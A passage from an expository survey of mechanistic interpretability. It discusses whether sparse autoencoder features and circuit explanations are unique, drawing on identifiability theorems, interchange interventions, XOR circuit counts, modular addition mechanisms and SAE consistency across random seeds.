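If a different vector g also rebuilds a, then D(f − g) = 0, so f and g must differ in at least spark(D) places. They can differ only where at least one of them is non-zero, so together they must have at least spark(D) non-zero entries. Since f has fewer than spark(D)/2, g must have more than spark(D)/2.

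The three arrows at 120 degrees from the toy model of superposition are a small example. Any two of them are independent, but all three add up to zero, so the spark is 3 and the theorem covers codes with one non-zero entry. A code with two may not be the sparsest, since (1, 1, 0) gives the same vector as (0, 0, −1). But an SAE with ReLU does not allow negative entries, and among non-negative codes (1, 1, 0) is the sparsest. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

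For activations with 768 coordinates, the spark can be at most 769, and a dictionary of 4,096 random directions would almost certainly reach that. Codes with 40 active latents would then be well within the theorem's limit for uniqueness. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that trained SAE dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. An exactly opposite pair would lower the spark to 2, and the theorem would then guarantee uniqueness only for the code with no active latents.

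A nearly opposite pair may leave the spark high and still cause trouble, because SAEs rebuild activations only approximately. Adding the same amount to both latents changes the code but hardly changes the result. Mathematicians therefore often use a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, which requires that for every f with few non-zero entries

(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Df‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

for some small δ. Roughly, any small set of columns must be almost at right angles. Checking this directly is hopeless for a large dictionary, since there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 latents from 4,096.

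### Recovering the dictionary as well

An SAE has to learn D, so it is not enough for the codes to be unique for a given D. An SAE can also recover the dictionary without recovering the codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for at least one dictionary, any accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. The theorem does not show that trained dictionaries are like this one, but an experiment on artificial data had a similar result.

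Nelson and colleagues generated vectors with 768 coordinates by combining a few of 4,096 random directions, and trained several SAEs that allowed negative activations. When they matched the latents of each pair of SAEs, the matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.935, where 1 means identical. But the sets of latents that the two encoders activated on the same input overlapped by only 49% (the number of shared latents divided by the number active in either). When they kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoders with a slower search algorithm, the overlap rose to 91%. The dictionaries therefore made the set of active latents and their values nearly unique for each input, but the SAEs' simple encoders had failed to find them.

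They also prove a positive result about two SAEs with the same number of latents and the same limit on active latents. The two will have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to the order and sign of the latents, if

- both rebuild almost every activation vector with little error,
- the latents active on any two inputs, taken together, satisfy the restricted isometry property,
- the latents occur in enough different combinations, so that two inputs sometimes have just one given latent in common, and any two latents sometimes occur on inputs with no active latents in common, and
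- the strengths of the latents in each combination vary enough, instead of always keeping the same ratio.

The differences between the two SAEs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The second condition is much easier to check than the usual one because it concerns only combinations that occur. Nelson and colleagues designed a modified SAE with these conditions in mind. It reached an overlap of 99.7% on the artificial data, but on activations from a small language model it had the lowest overlap of the four versions they tested.

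Nelson and colleagues call this kind of stability a bare minimum for some uses of SAEs, because two different candidate mechanisms "surely cannot both be correct". But both can be correct if they describe the same structure, as two sets of axes can describe the same plane.

Other theorems assume that a network has true features and give conditions for finding them. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a large enough SAE has only one best solution, which recovers the true features, if no two features' directions have a positive dot product and in the limit where almost every input contains only one feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) limits how many features each data point can contain. When the total number of features is unknown, its theorem essentially identifies the *smallest* set of features that meets the conditions.

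One can also use more informative data. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under certain assumptions, this method provably recovers the concepts that varied, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method cannot separate them. An analyst with data in which they change separately could, so failing to separate two concepts is not evidence that the network combines them.

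### What sparsity favours in the coloured shapes

Leask and colleagues' coloured shapes are a good test of these criteria because we know what is in the data. Let the three colours and three shapes again have directions of length one, all at right angles, so that the vector for a blue square has length √2. Six separate latents and nine combined ones both rebuild it perfectly, but the combined latents lower the sparsity penalty from 2 to √2 (about 1.41). Merging n equally strong properties into one latent lowers the penalty from n to √n, so the saving grows with n.

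An SAE can lower the penalty this way only if its dictionary has enough latents for the combinations. With eight, it could use five for red, green and the three shapes, and the other three for blue circle, blue square and blue triangle. If all nine inputs are equally common, the average penalty is then (6 × 2 + 3 × 1.41)/9, or about 1.80. An analyst inspecting this dictionary would find latents for red and green but none for blue alone. With nine latents, the SAE can have one for each combination, which lowers the average to 1.41.

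For SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their activations, the result depends on the limit. If the limit is two, both dictionaries can rebuild every input perfectly, so the loss is the same for both. If the limit is one, only the dictionary of combinations can do this.

A dictionary containing all fifteen directions would have a spark of 3, because the directions for blue, square and blue square are linearly dependent. By the spark theorem, any code with one active latent is then the sparsest, which supports "blue square" over "blue" plus "square".

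This preference for combinations depends partly on colour and shape always being equally strong. Suppose an input contains blue at strength 2 and square at strength 1. Using only the "blue square" latent leaves a squared error of at least 0.5, and gives a lower loss than separate latents only if λ is above about 0.7. Independent variation in strength is therefore evidence for separate properties, which is presumably why Nelson and colleagues need strengths to vary. But a larger dictionary could reduce the error by adding more "blue square" latents for different ratios of colour to shape.

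The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, but a rule that preferred the smallest set of features would choose the six properties. The theorem about extreme sparsity applies to neither dictionary. Every input contains two of the six properties, which is too many for the theorem. Only one of the nine combinations appears in each input, but "blue square" and "blue circle" have a dot product of 1/2, and the theorem does not allow positive dot products. So even with complete knowledge of the data, we need a reason for choosing one criterion before we can call its answer *the* decomposition.

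### The form a unit can take

A method must also assume what kind of thing a unit is. A standard SAE assumes each unit is a single direction, which does not suit everything networks represent. For example, Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week around a circle.

A circle needs two dimensions. If the days of the week are numbered from 0 to 6, day j can go at the point (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)), and moving forward one day is a rotation of about 51 degrees. The first coordinate is about 0.62 for both day 1 and day 6, so it does not identify the day by itself. The second coordinate is different for every day, but it puts day 3 between day 0 and day 1, so it loses their order. Any other pair of perpendicular axes in the plane would describe the circle equally well. The plane is therefore a better candidate for a unit than either axis.

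An SAE could still rebuild the seven points with seven latents, one for each day. The order of the days would then appear only in the angles between the latents' directions, so someone reading a list of latents would miss it. According to Leask and colleagues, the circle appeared in GPT-2, an early language model, when researchers looked at what a cluster of SAE latents rebuilt together. Newer methods look for multidimensional units from the start. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes a method by Fel and colleagues that finds multidimensional blocks for visual concepts, and notes that the coordinates inside a block are defined only up to rotation.

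A unit could also be a product of two vectors. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem with adding concept directions. If the vector for "cats chase dogs" is cats + chase + dogs, then "dogs chase cats" has the same vector. A network that distinguishes the two sentences must represent which animal does the chasing.

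They propose that the network pairs each *filler*, such as "cats", with a *role*, such as subject. If the filler has vector f and the role has vector r, their tensor product f ⊗ r is a table that contains every coordinate of f multiplied by every coordinate of r. The network's representation of the whole sentence is then

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where W and b turn the summed table into a vector of the right size. If the role vectors are (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object, for example, the table has the subject's vector in its first column and the object's in its second, so exchanging the cats and dogs changes the table.

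To test the idea, McCoy and colleagues trained a model that had to use this formula to imitate a network's representations. They then fed the imitations to the later part of the network in place of the originals. The network's behaviour changed little, if at all, in three kinds of small network and in seven large language models. Editing the imitations also had the expected effects. When they moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the sentence had described a clever lawyer.

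An analyst could instead use a separate direction for every pairing, such as "cats as subject". With 10,000 words and 10 roles, that would take 100,000 directions, whereas the formula uses only 10,010 vectors. More importantly, the two accounts make different predictions about new pairings. McCoy and colleagues trained their model on sentences that contained "scientist" but never as the subject, and the model still worked when "scientist" was the subject. A list of unrelated directions would have no direction for that pairing. This is fairly strong evidence that the networks build such representations systematically, and it shows that the form of a unit need not depend only on the analyst's preference.

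However, the formula does not make every part of the representation unique, because a change to W can undo any invertible change to all the filler vectors, as with two linear layers. The formula also presupposes a list of fillers and roles, and a different list might work equally well.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers can start with an algorithm and look for its variables inside the network, instead of looking for units without knowing what they are for. Suppose a network receives four items and has to decide whether "Do the first two match?" and "Do the last two match?" have the same answer. One algorithm answers each question separately and then compares the answers.

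To look for the first comparison in the network, an analyst takes two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Let the base be A A B C, for which the comparisons give "same" and "different", so the correct output is no. Let the source be D E F F, whose first two items differ. If we run the algorithm on the base but take the first comparison from the source, the comparisons give "different" and "different", and the output becomes yes. The analyst then does the corresponding thing to the network:

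1. Run the network on both inputs and record the activation vectors at some layer.
2. Apply a reversible map φ to both vectors. The analyst has assigned some of the resulting coordinates to the first comparison.
3. Replace those coordinates in the base with the source's, reverse the map, and run the rest of the network.
4. Check whether the network also answers yes.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of base–source pairs for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. The method is ordinary patching of neurons if φ leaves the vectors unchanged, and patching of directions if φ is a rotation. Researchers usually train φ to make the answers match and then measure the accuracy on new pairs.

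The choice of φ matters because we can divide the same system into different variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with a small circuit for the same task. One description has a variable for each comparison, B₁ and B₂. Another has D₁, which equals B₁, and D₂, which holds the final answer. We can translate exactly between them, because B₂ is "same" precisely when D₁ and D₂ agree. But setting B₂ alone in the first description means setting D₂ in the second to a value that depends on D₁. The variables we get therefore depend on which interventions we treat as basic.

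### Unrestricted maps

If φ can be any reversible map, interchange intervention accuracy cannot distinguish between rival algorithms. Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task can then match any network perfectly, provided that

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite strings of text can,
- no layer gives two different inputs the same activations,
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output,
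- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables and leave at least one spare in each layer, and
- the network already solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for newly initialised transformers if their weights and activations are exact real numbers. They note that the third can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be too narrow for some words ever to be the most likely prediction. The theorem also covers only interventions that use values other inputs could produce, but researchers normally apply the method this way.

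The proof works because each activation vector belongs to only one input, so the map φ can act like a very large lookup table. It identifies the input that produced the vector, computes the algorithm's variable for that input, and puts the result in the coordinate that the analyst will exchange. After the exchange, the reverse map produces activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. Because the map performs the algorithm's computation, the network need not have done so.

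Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice, even for networks that did not meet the last condition. One task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct answer is "Juana". With flexible non-linear maps, they could match an algorithm for this task perfectly to language models with random weights, and less accurately to small trained models that had never learned the task. In a network for the comparison task, linear maps made the comparisons seem harder to find in the third layer than in the first, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

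The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a reasonable amount of data. Accuracy for one algorithm on the comparison task never rose much above chance, probably because the maps were not flexible enough. Accuracy was also low when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training. So testing on new kinds of input can expose at least some maps that have only memorised the answers.

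Philosophers faced a similar problem with early accounts of computation, which held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping exists between their states. As Geiger and colleagues recount, a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to meet and that only some mappings should count. Requiring φ to be linear is one such restriction, and the theorem does not apply to linear maps. But the restriction is justified only if networks represent the relevant variables linearly, which is part of what we wanted to find out. Over the course of training, linear maps followed a model's actual performance more closely than non-linear ones did. Sutter and colleagues thought this favoured linear representation, but they could not give a formal justification.

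### False variables with linear maps

An analyst using linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron, added to a language model, that records the gender of a sentence's subject. It has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model does. Yet an analyst who patches a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction for grammatical number can make gender seem to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

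For example, let the first coordinate be the useless neuron, with −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let the model choose a plural verb when the second coordinate is positive. A sentence about one man has activations (−1, −0.5), and a sentence about one woman has (1, −0.5), so the model chooses a singular verb for both. The woman's sentence is √2 further along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 than the man's. Moving the man's sentence to the woman's position along that direction adds (1, 1) to its activations. The result is (0, 0.5), so the model chooses a plural verb. The difference in gender has changed the second coordinate, which determines number, although the model doesn't use gender to choose the verb.

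They prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs by some property, another steers the output, and the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. They found such a map from gender to verb number in the language model Pythia-1b, without adding a neuron. They also studied two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which other researchers had suggested might have a variable for carrying a one. They found two dimensions in which patching changed the tens digit as the carrying algorithm predicts, but removing those dimensions lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not normally use them, though not proof, because other components might have compensated for the loss.

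An analyst can also sometimes detect a false variable from the geometry of the activations, even when its interchange intervention accuracy is high. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region where patching produced singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the plural region. For the two false variables, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

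## Small networks in which every explanation can be checked

Sutter and colleagues proved that rival algorithms can match the same network perfectly if analysts may use any reversible map. Researchers normally use much simpler maps, so the usual criteria might still leave only one explanation. They can test this on a network small enough that they can list the candidate explanations and count how many meet those criteria.

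### Two algorithms for XOR

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for it is "(a or b) and not (a and b)". Another is "(a and not b) or (b and not a)".

| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
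| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms always give the same output, so an analyst has to look at their intermediate variables to tell them apart. The values of "a or b" and "a and b" are the same on (0, 1) as on (1, 0), but the value of "b and not a" is different. Suppose we run a network on (0, 1) and copy in whatever represents "b and not a" from a run on (1, 0). If the network uses the second algorithm, its answer should change from 1 to 0. If it uses the first, copying its variables between these two inputs should change nothing.

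This works for very simple networks. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), and subtracts twice the second from the first. It passes every such test for the first algorithm but cannot pass for the second algorithm, because neither neuron distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0). A network that adds ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) passes for the second algorithm but not for the first.

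Suppose one network contains all four neurons. It gives the first calculation a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.4, and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5. The first algorithm still passes every test. But when we copy "b and not a" from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the total falls only from 1 to 0.6, and the network still outputs 1. The second algorithm fails this test, although the network carries it out too. An analyst could detect its effect from the 0.4 fall in the total, but not from the outputs alone.

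### Counting the explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

- **Circuit first.** They ran each possible subnetwork on its own, with everything else removed, and kept those that made no errors. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, by splitting its activations into a low range (0) and a high range (1) and finding a gate that fitted.
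- **Algorithm first.** They started with a logical formula and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

Neither method gave a unique answer. In one network they found

- 85 circuits that computed XOR without error,
- an average of about 536 readings of each circuit, or 45,543 in total,
- a perfect match for both of the algorithms they tried, and
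- 159 sets of locations for those two algorithms.

Other networks gave similar results. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. These figures exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one reading of one circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one location for one algorithm.

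Imperfect training does not seem to be the reason these networks have several explanations. Adding noise to the inputs during training reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but it raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

More than one explanation met the criteria here, even though the analysts kept the question, the method and its settings the same. This differs from the problem with SAEs, where the features found depend on the dictionary size.

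### How much the explanations differ

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition is broad, so some explanations that count as incompatible hardly differ.

For one circuit in another network, they list all 24 readings. The first two assign the same value to every neuron on every input. Let p mean "a and b are equal" and q mean "a and b are not both 1". The output neuron computes "not p" in one reading and "q and not p" in the other. These gates give different outputs only when p and q are both 0, which never happens, because if a and b differ they cannot both be 1. The 24 readings fall into six groups of four, and readings in the same group differ only on combinations of values that no input produces.

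Some of the remaining variety comes from requiring every variable to be 0 or 1. The thresholds in the list imply that each of the circuit's first-layer neurons has three levels of activation: high when both inputs are 0, low when both are 1, and intermediate otherwise. With only two values, an analyst has to either group the intermediate level with the high one and call the neuron "not both", or group it with the low one and call the neuron "neither". Allowing three values would remove the need to choose.

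The algorithm-first results for this network are also less permissive than they look from the totals. Only four of the 56 formulas for XOR passed. All four use "a or b" and "a and b", so "(a and not b) or (b and not a)" was not among them. The four amount to two formulas, each written in two logically equivalent ways, and one of the two only adds a second check of "a or b".

So the totals overstate the disagreement, though some of it is real. In this network, either of two neurons could represent "a or b", and rewriting the formula does not determine which. It is unclear how many of the 45,543 readings of the first network would remain distinct if someone sorted them in the same way.

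### Living with several explanations

Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses, including accepting that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network, provided researchers state which of these they want. They are less optimistic about choosing the simplest explanation. In their experiments, this criterion did not narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

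Researchers could also adopt stricter criteria. Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including those of components that the usual tests ignore. This would help with the four-neuron XOR network, because anyone who claimed that it used only the first algorithm would have to explain what the other two neurons did, and would find that they supplied 40% of the total. Another option is to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test, as Hu and colleagues recommend.

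Finally, there may be no way to find a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison is encouraging because physicists can usually translate between the two. Having two explanations of a network is just as harmless if someone can translate one into the other, but an analyst would have to show that for each pair.

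### Successive accounts of modular addition

Explanations of small networks have also changed over time. The best-known case is modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 9 + 7 = 4 if the modulus is 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add with a modulus of 113. They found that it represents each number as an angle and stores the sine and cosine of that angle, at five different frequencies. To add two numbers, it uses the identity

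cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

where w sets the frequency. The network therefore has to multiply, which is puzzling because ReLU neurons do not multiply their inputs together. Nanda and colleagues ran all 12,769 pairs of numbers through the network and found directions in the MLP's activations that closely matched cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). This established that the MLP produced the right result, but not how.

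One of the researchers later conjectured that the MLP used another identity, xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. ReLU neurons can approximate a square with line segments, so they could multiply x and y by subtracting one approximate square from another.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found something else. They used a modulus of 59 and a simpler transformer whose attention heads give both numbers equal weight. The MLP then receives the angle for (a + b)/2 and has to double it. Each neuron mainly handles one frequency k and has its own phase φ, which is a position around a circle. Its effect on a possible answer c has almost exactly twice that phase. Adding up the neurons for one frequency approximates an integral around the whole circle:

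∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. In the main network, the sum of the rectangles differed from the true integral by 3 to 5%.

Yip and colleagues also used this account to prove limits on the error without running every input. The limits were loose, at 48 to 70% of the size of the integral, which the researchers attribute to not fully understanding how the rectangles' errors cancel. They then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, and in those 100, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise reports neurons with one frequency and a doubled phase.

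This looks more like ordinary scientific correction than relativity to the analyst. The first account described what the MLP computes, and the other two tried to explain how, so the first need not be wrong. The squares and the integral are competing explanations, and the evidence favours the integral in the networks that Yip and colleagues studied. The doubled phases fit both, because squaring a cosine also doubles its phase. Better evidence for the integral is that the phases in the main network are spread roughly evenly around the circle, as they should be if each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. However, only 54 of the 100 networks with matching frequencies passed a test for this even spread. All of these networks also differ from the original one, so the results do not rule out the squares conjecture for that network.

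Their study also shows that fitting a network's outputs is not enough, because a formula can fit them better and still describe the main mechanism worse. If the network only computed the integral, it would be less certain of its answer for some pairs of numbers than for others. A formula without this unevenness explained 98% of the variance in the outputs, compared with 86% for the integral. It fitted better because most neurons also respond slightly to double their main frequency, which compensates for the unevenness that the main mechanism produces.

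The analysts' interests still mattered. Someone who only wanted to know the MLP's outputs could have stopped at a table of its output for every input. Yip and colleagues wanted a shorter explanation, but they could not choose which short explanation would work. The groups of neurons that share a frequency are also fairly good candidates for objective units, since a single frequency explains over 96% of the variance in the input for most neurons. An individual neuron is a weaker candidate because it is only one rectangle among many.

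### Planting the right answer

Researchers can also make artificial activations from a list of features they chose in advance and check whether an SAE recovers the list.

In an early test, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) used two pairs of features. Each input contained one feature from each pair, much like a colour and a shape. They trained a toy network to compress the inputs into two dimensions, then trained SAEs on the compressed representations. The toy network represented the two features in each pair as opposite directions, with the two pairs at right angles. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals between these directions, which correspond to combinations of one feature from each pair.

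Lawrence Chan, who had worked on both modular addition studies, objected that the diagonals were the natural axes of the data. When the two features in an input always have equal strength, every data point lies on a diagonal. Anders agreed that in this case the true features were not the ones he had claimed.

The objection is weaker for a second dataset, in which the strengths varied independently. The points fill a square evenly, so the variance is the same in every direction. The sparsity penalty is still slightly lower for the diagonals. If the strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the penalty averages about 0.94 for the diagonals and 1 for the planted features.

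In a third dataset, 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. By the same calculation, the planted features are now the better solution, at about 0.63 against 0.77. More SAEs found the planted features, but not reliably. So the SAEs trained on the second dataset did what their training objective rewarded, while at least some of those trained on the third seem to have failed to do so.

Larger tests have had mixed results. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, a new training method recovered nearly all of 4,096 planted features from 128-coordinate vectors that each combined only three features. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs generally failed to recover all the planted features when those features were less sparse, which is consistent with the paper's theorem about extreme sparsity.

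Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features in vectors with 100 coordinates, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active latents. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three SAEs recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in language models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, largely the most common ones. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variance, so comparing them on that measure would not reveal which had recovered more features.

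These SAEs disagreed even though there was a right answer, so disagreement between methods is not by itself evidence that no right answer exists. Better reconstruction also does not always mean better recovery of the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger test in which features are correlated and some belong to hierarchies. In this test, one type of SAE with a more flexible encoder reconstructed the activations better without learning the planted features.

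Even when the answer is known, researchers must decide what counts as recovering it. Korznikov and colleagues compared each planted direction with the closest latent, and in one result counted a match only if the cosine similarity was above 0.8. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a similarity of about 0.71 to each, so it would count as recovering neither. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses two scores, one for whether the directions match and one for whether the latents are active on the right inputs. Nelson and colleagues found that an SAE can do well on the first and badly on the second.

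A feature planted in the data also need not be a unit in a network. Most of these tests involve no network. The researchers make the activations by adding up directions, so the tests assume that features are directions that add together. An SAE's success on them doesn't show that language models satisfy this assumption, though failure is still a reason to distrust the SAE.

The planted list of features may not be the only one that fits the data. In Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, picking a colour and a shape at random produces the same data as picking one of the nine combinations at random, so which features count as planted depends on how the researcher wrote the procedure.

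### Whether larger networks allow more explanations

Small networks may not be a good guide to large ones. In the Boolean networks, the number of explanations rose steeply with width, which suggests that large networks would have far more. But when Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, possibly because a network with more to do has less spare capacity for duplicates. A language model is much larger than these networks and also has much more to do, so the two effects would push the number of explanations in opposite directions.

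Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could list circuits only for its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that made no errors. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, it can be combined with each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that it persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

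## Sparse autoencoders retrained, resized and compared with random controls

Researchers can check an SAE trained on artificial data against a list of planted features, but they have no such list for a language model. They can instead test whether the SAE gives consistent results when they retrain it from a different random start or give it a larger dictionary. They can also apply it to an untrained network as a control. If the SAE's latents change while the network and the question stay the same, the boundaries of those latents depend at least partly on the method.

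### Changing the random seed

Training starts with random numbers in the encoder and decoder, and a setting called the seed determines those numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose had to match them before comparing two SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors, which determine when a latent is active, and once on the decoder vectors, which determine what the latent adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both runs, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

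By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, while two with about 131,000 latents each on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

The analysts chose the threshold of 0.7 because most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar. It is also well above chance, since in 768 dimensions the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.15. But two "shared" latents need not be identical, because a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees between them.

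Training more SAEs turned up new latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero with more seeds. Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in a second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. An analyst who had trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the country-name latent.

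Agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or let more latents be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Agreement was higher among ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty than among TopK SAEs, which allow only a fixed number k of active latents per input. Earlier researchers found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and ReLU. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the shape of the loss, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not list the features a model really uses.

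### Whether better settings remove the disagreement

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that this conclusion is too pessimistic. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M, and their TopK SAEs reached a consistency of 0.80.

That number is the average similarity of the matched pairs, while 42% is the share of pairs above a threshold, so the two are not comparable. If 60% of latents had partners at 0.98 and the other 40% had partners at 0.5, the average would be 0.79. Song and colleagues also tried a range of settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest consistency. Still, the improvement seems to be real. About 83% of their matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model compared written explanations of the two latents in a sample of these pairs and rated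 their similarity of meaning at 8.3 out of 10 on average, against 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

They rank TopK above ReLU, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. The disagreement may arise partly because many latents in their ReLU SAEs were rarely active, and rare latents lower the average similarity. Even in the TopK SAEs, similarity averaged 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common.

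In their experiments with artificial data, SAEs could learn different latents even when each had found the planted features. In one test they planted 80 features and gave the SAEs 160 latents. The planted features had an average similarity of 0.95 to their matches in an SAE, but two SAEs had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. When an SAE has more latents than there are features, it can learn several good matches for one feature, and different runs learn different ones.

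SAEs can learn the same features in every run without those features being the correct ones. An SAE that always learned the nine combinations of colour and shape would be perfectly consistent, but an analyst might still have good reason to prefer the six separate properties. Song and colleagues treat consistency only as a prerequisite for canonical units.

### Which latents reappear

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability one latent at a time. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at once. They took one SAE as the anchor and calculated for each of its latents

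reappearance rate = (number of other SAEs with a similar latent) / 95

where "similar" means that the decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average rate was about 0.75. They called a latent stable if its rate was at least 95%, which was true of 52% of latents, and unstable if its rate was at most 5%, which was true of 10%. The remaining 38% turned up in some runs but not in others.

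These shares depended on the type of SAE. JumpReLU, in the table below, learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active latents.

| SAE type | Active latents per input | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
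| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU SAEs had the most repeatable latents but the worst reconstruction, so an analyst has to trade one against the other. Longer training made TopK SAEs more stable, but the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (words or word-pieces).

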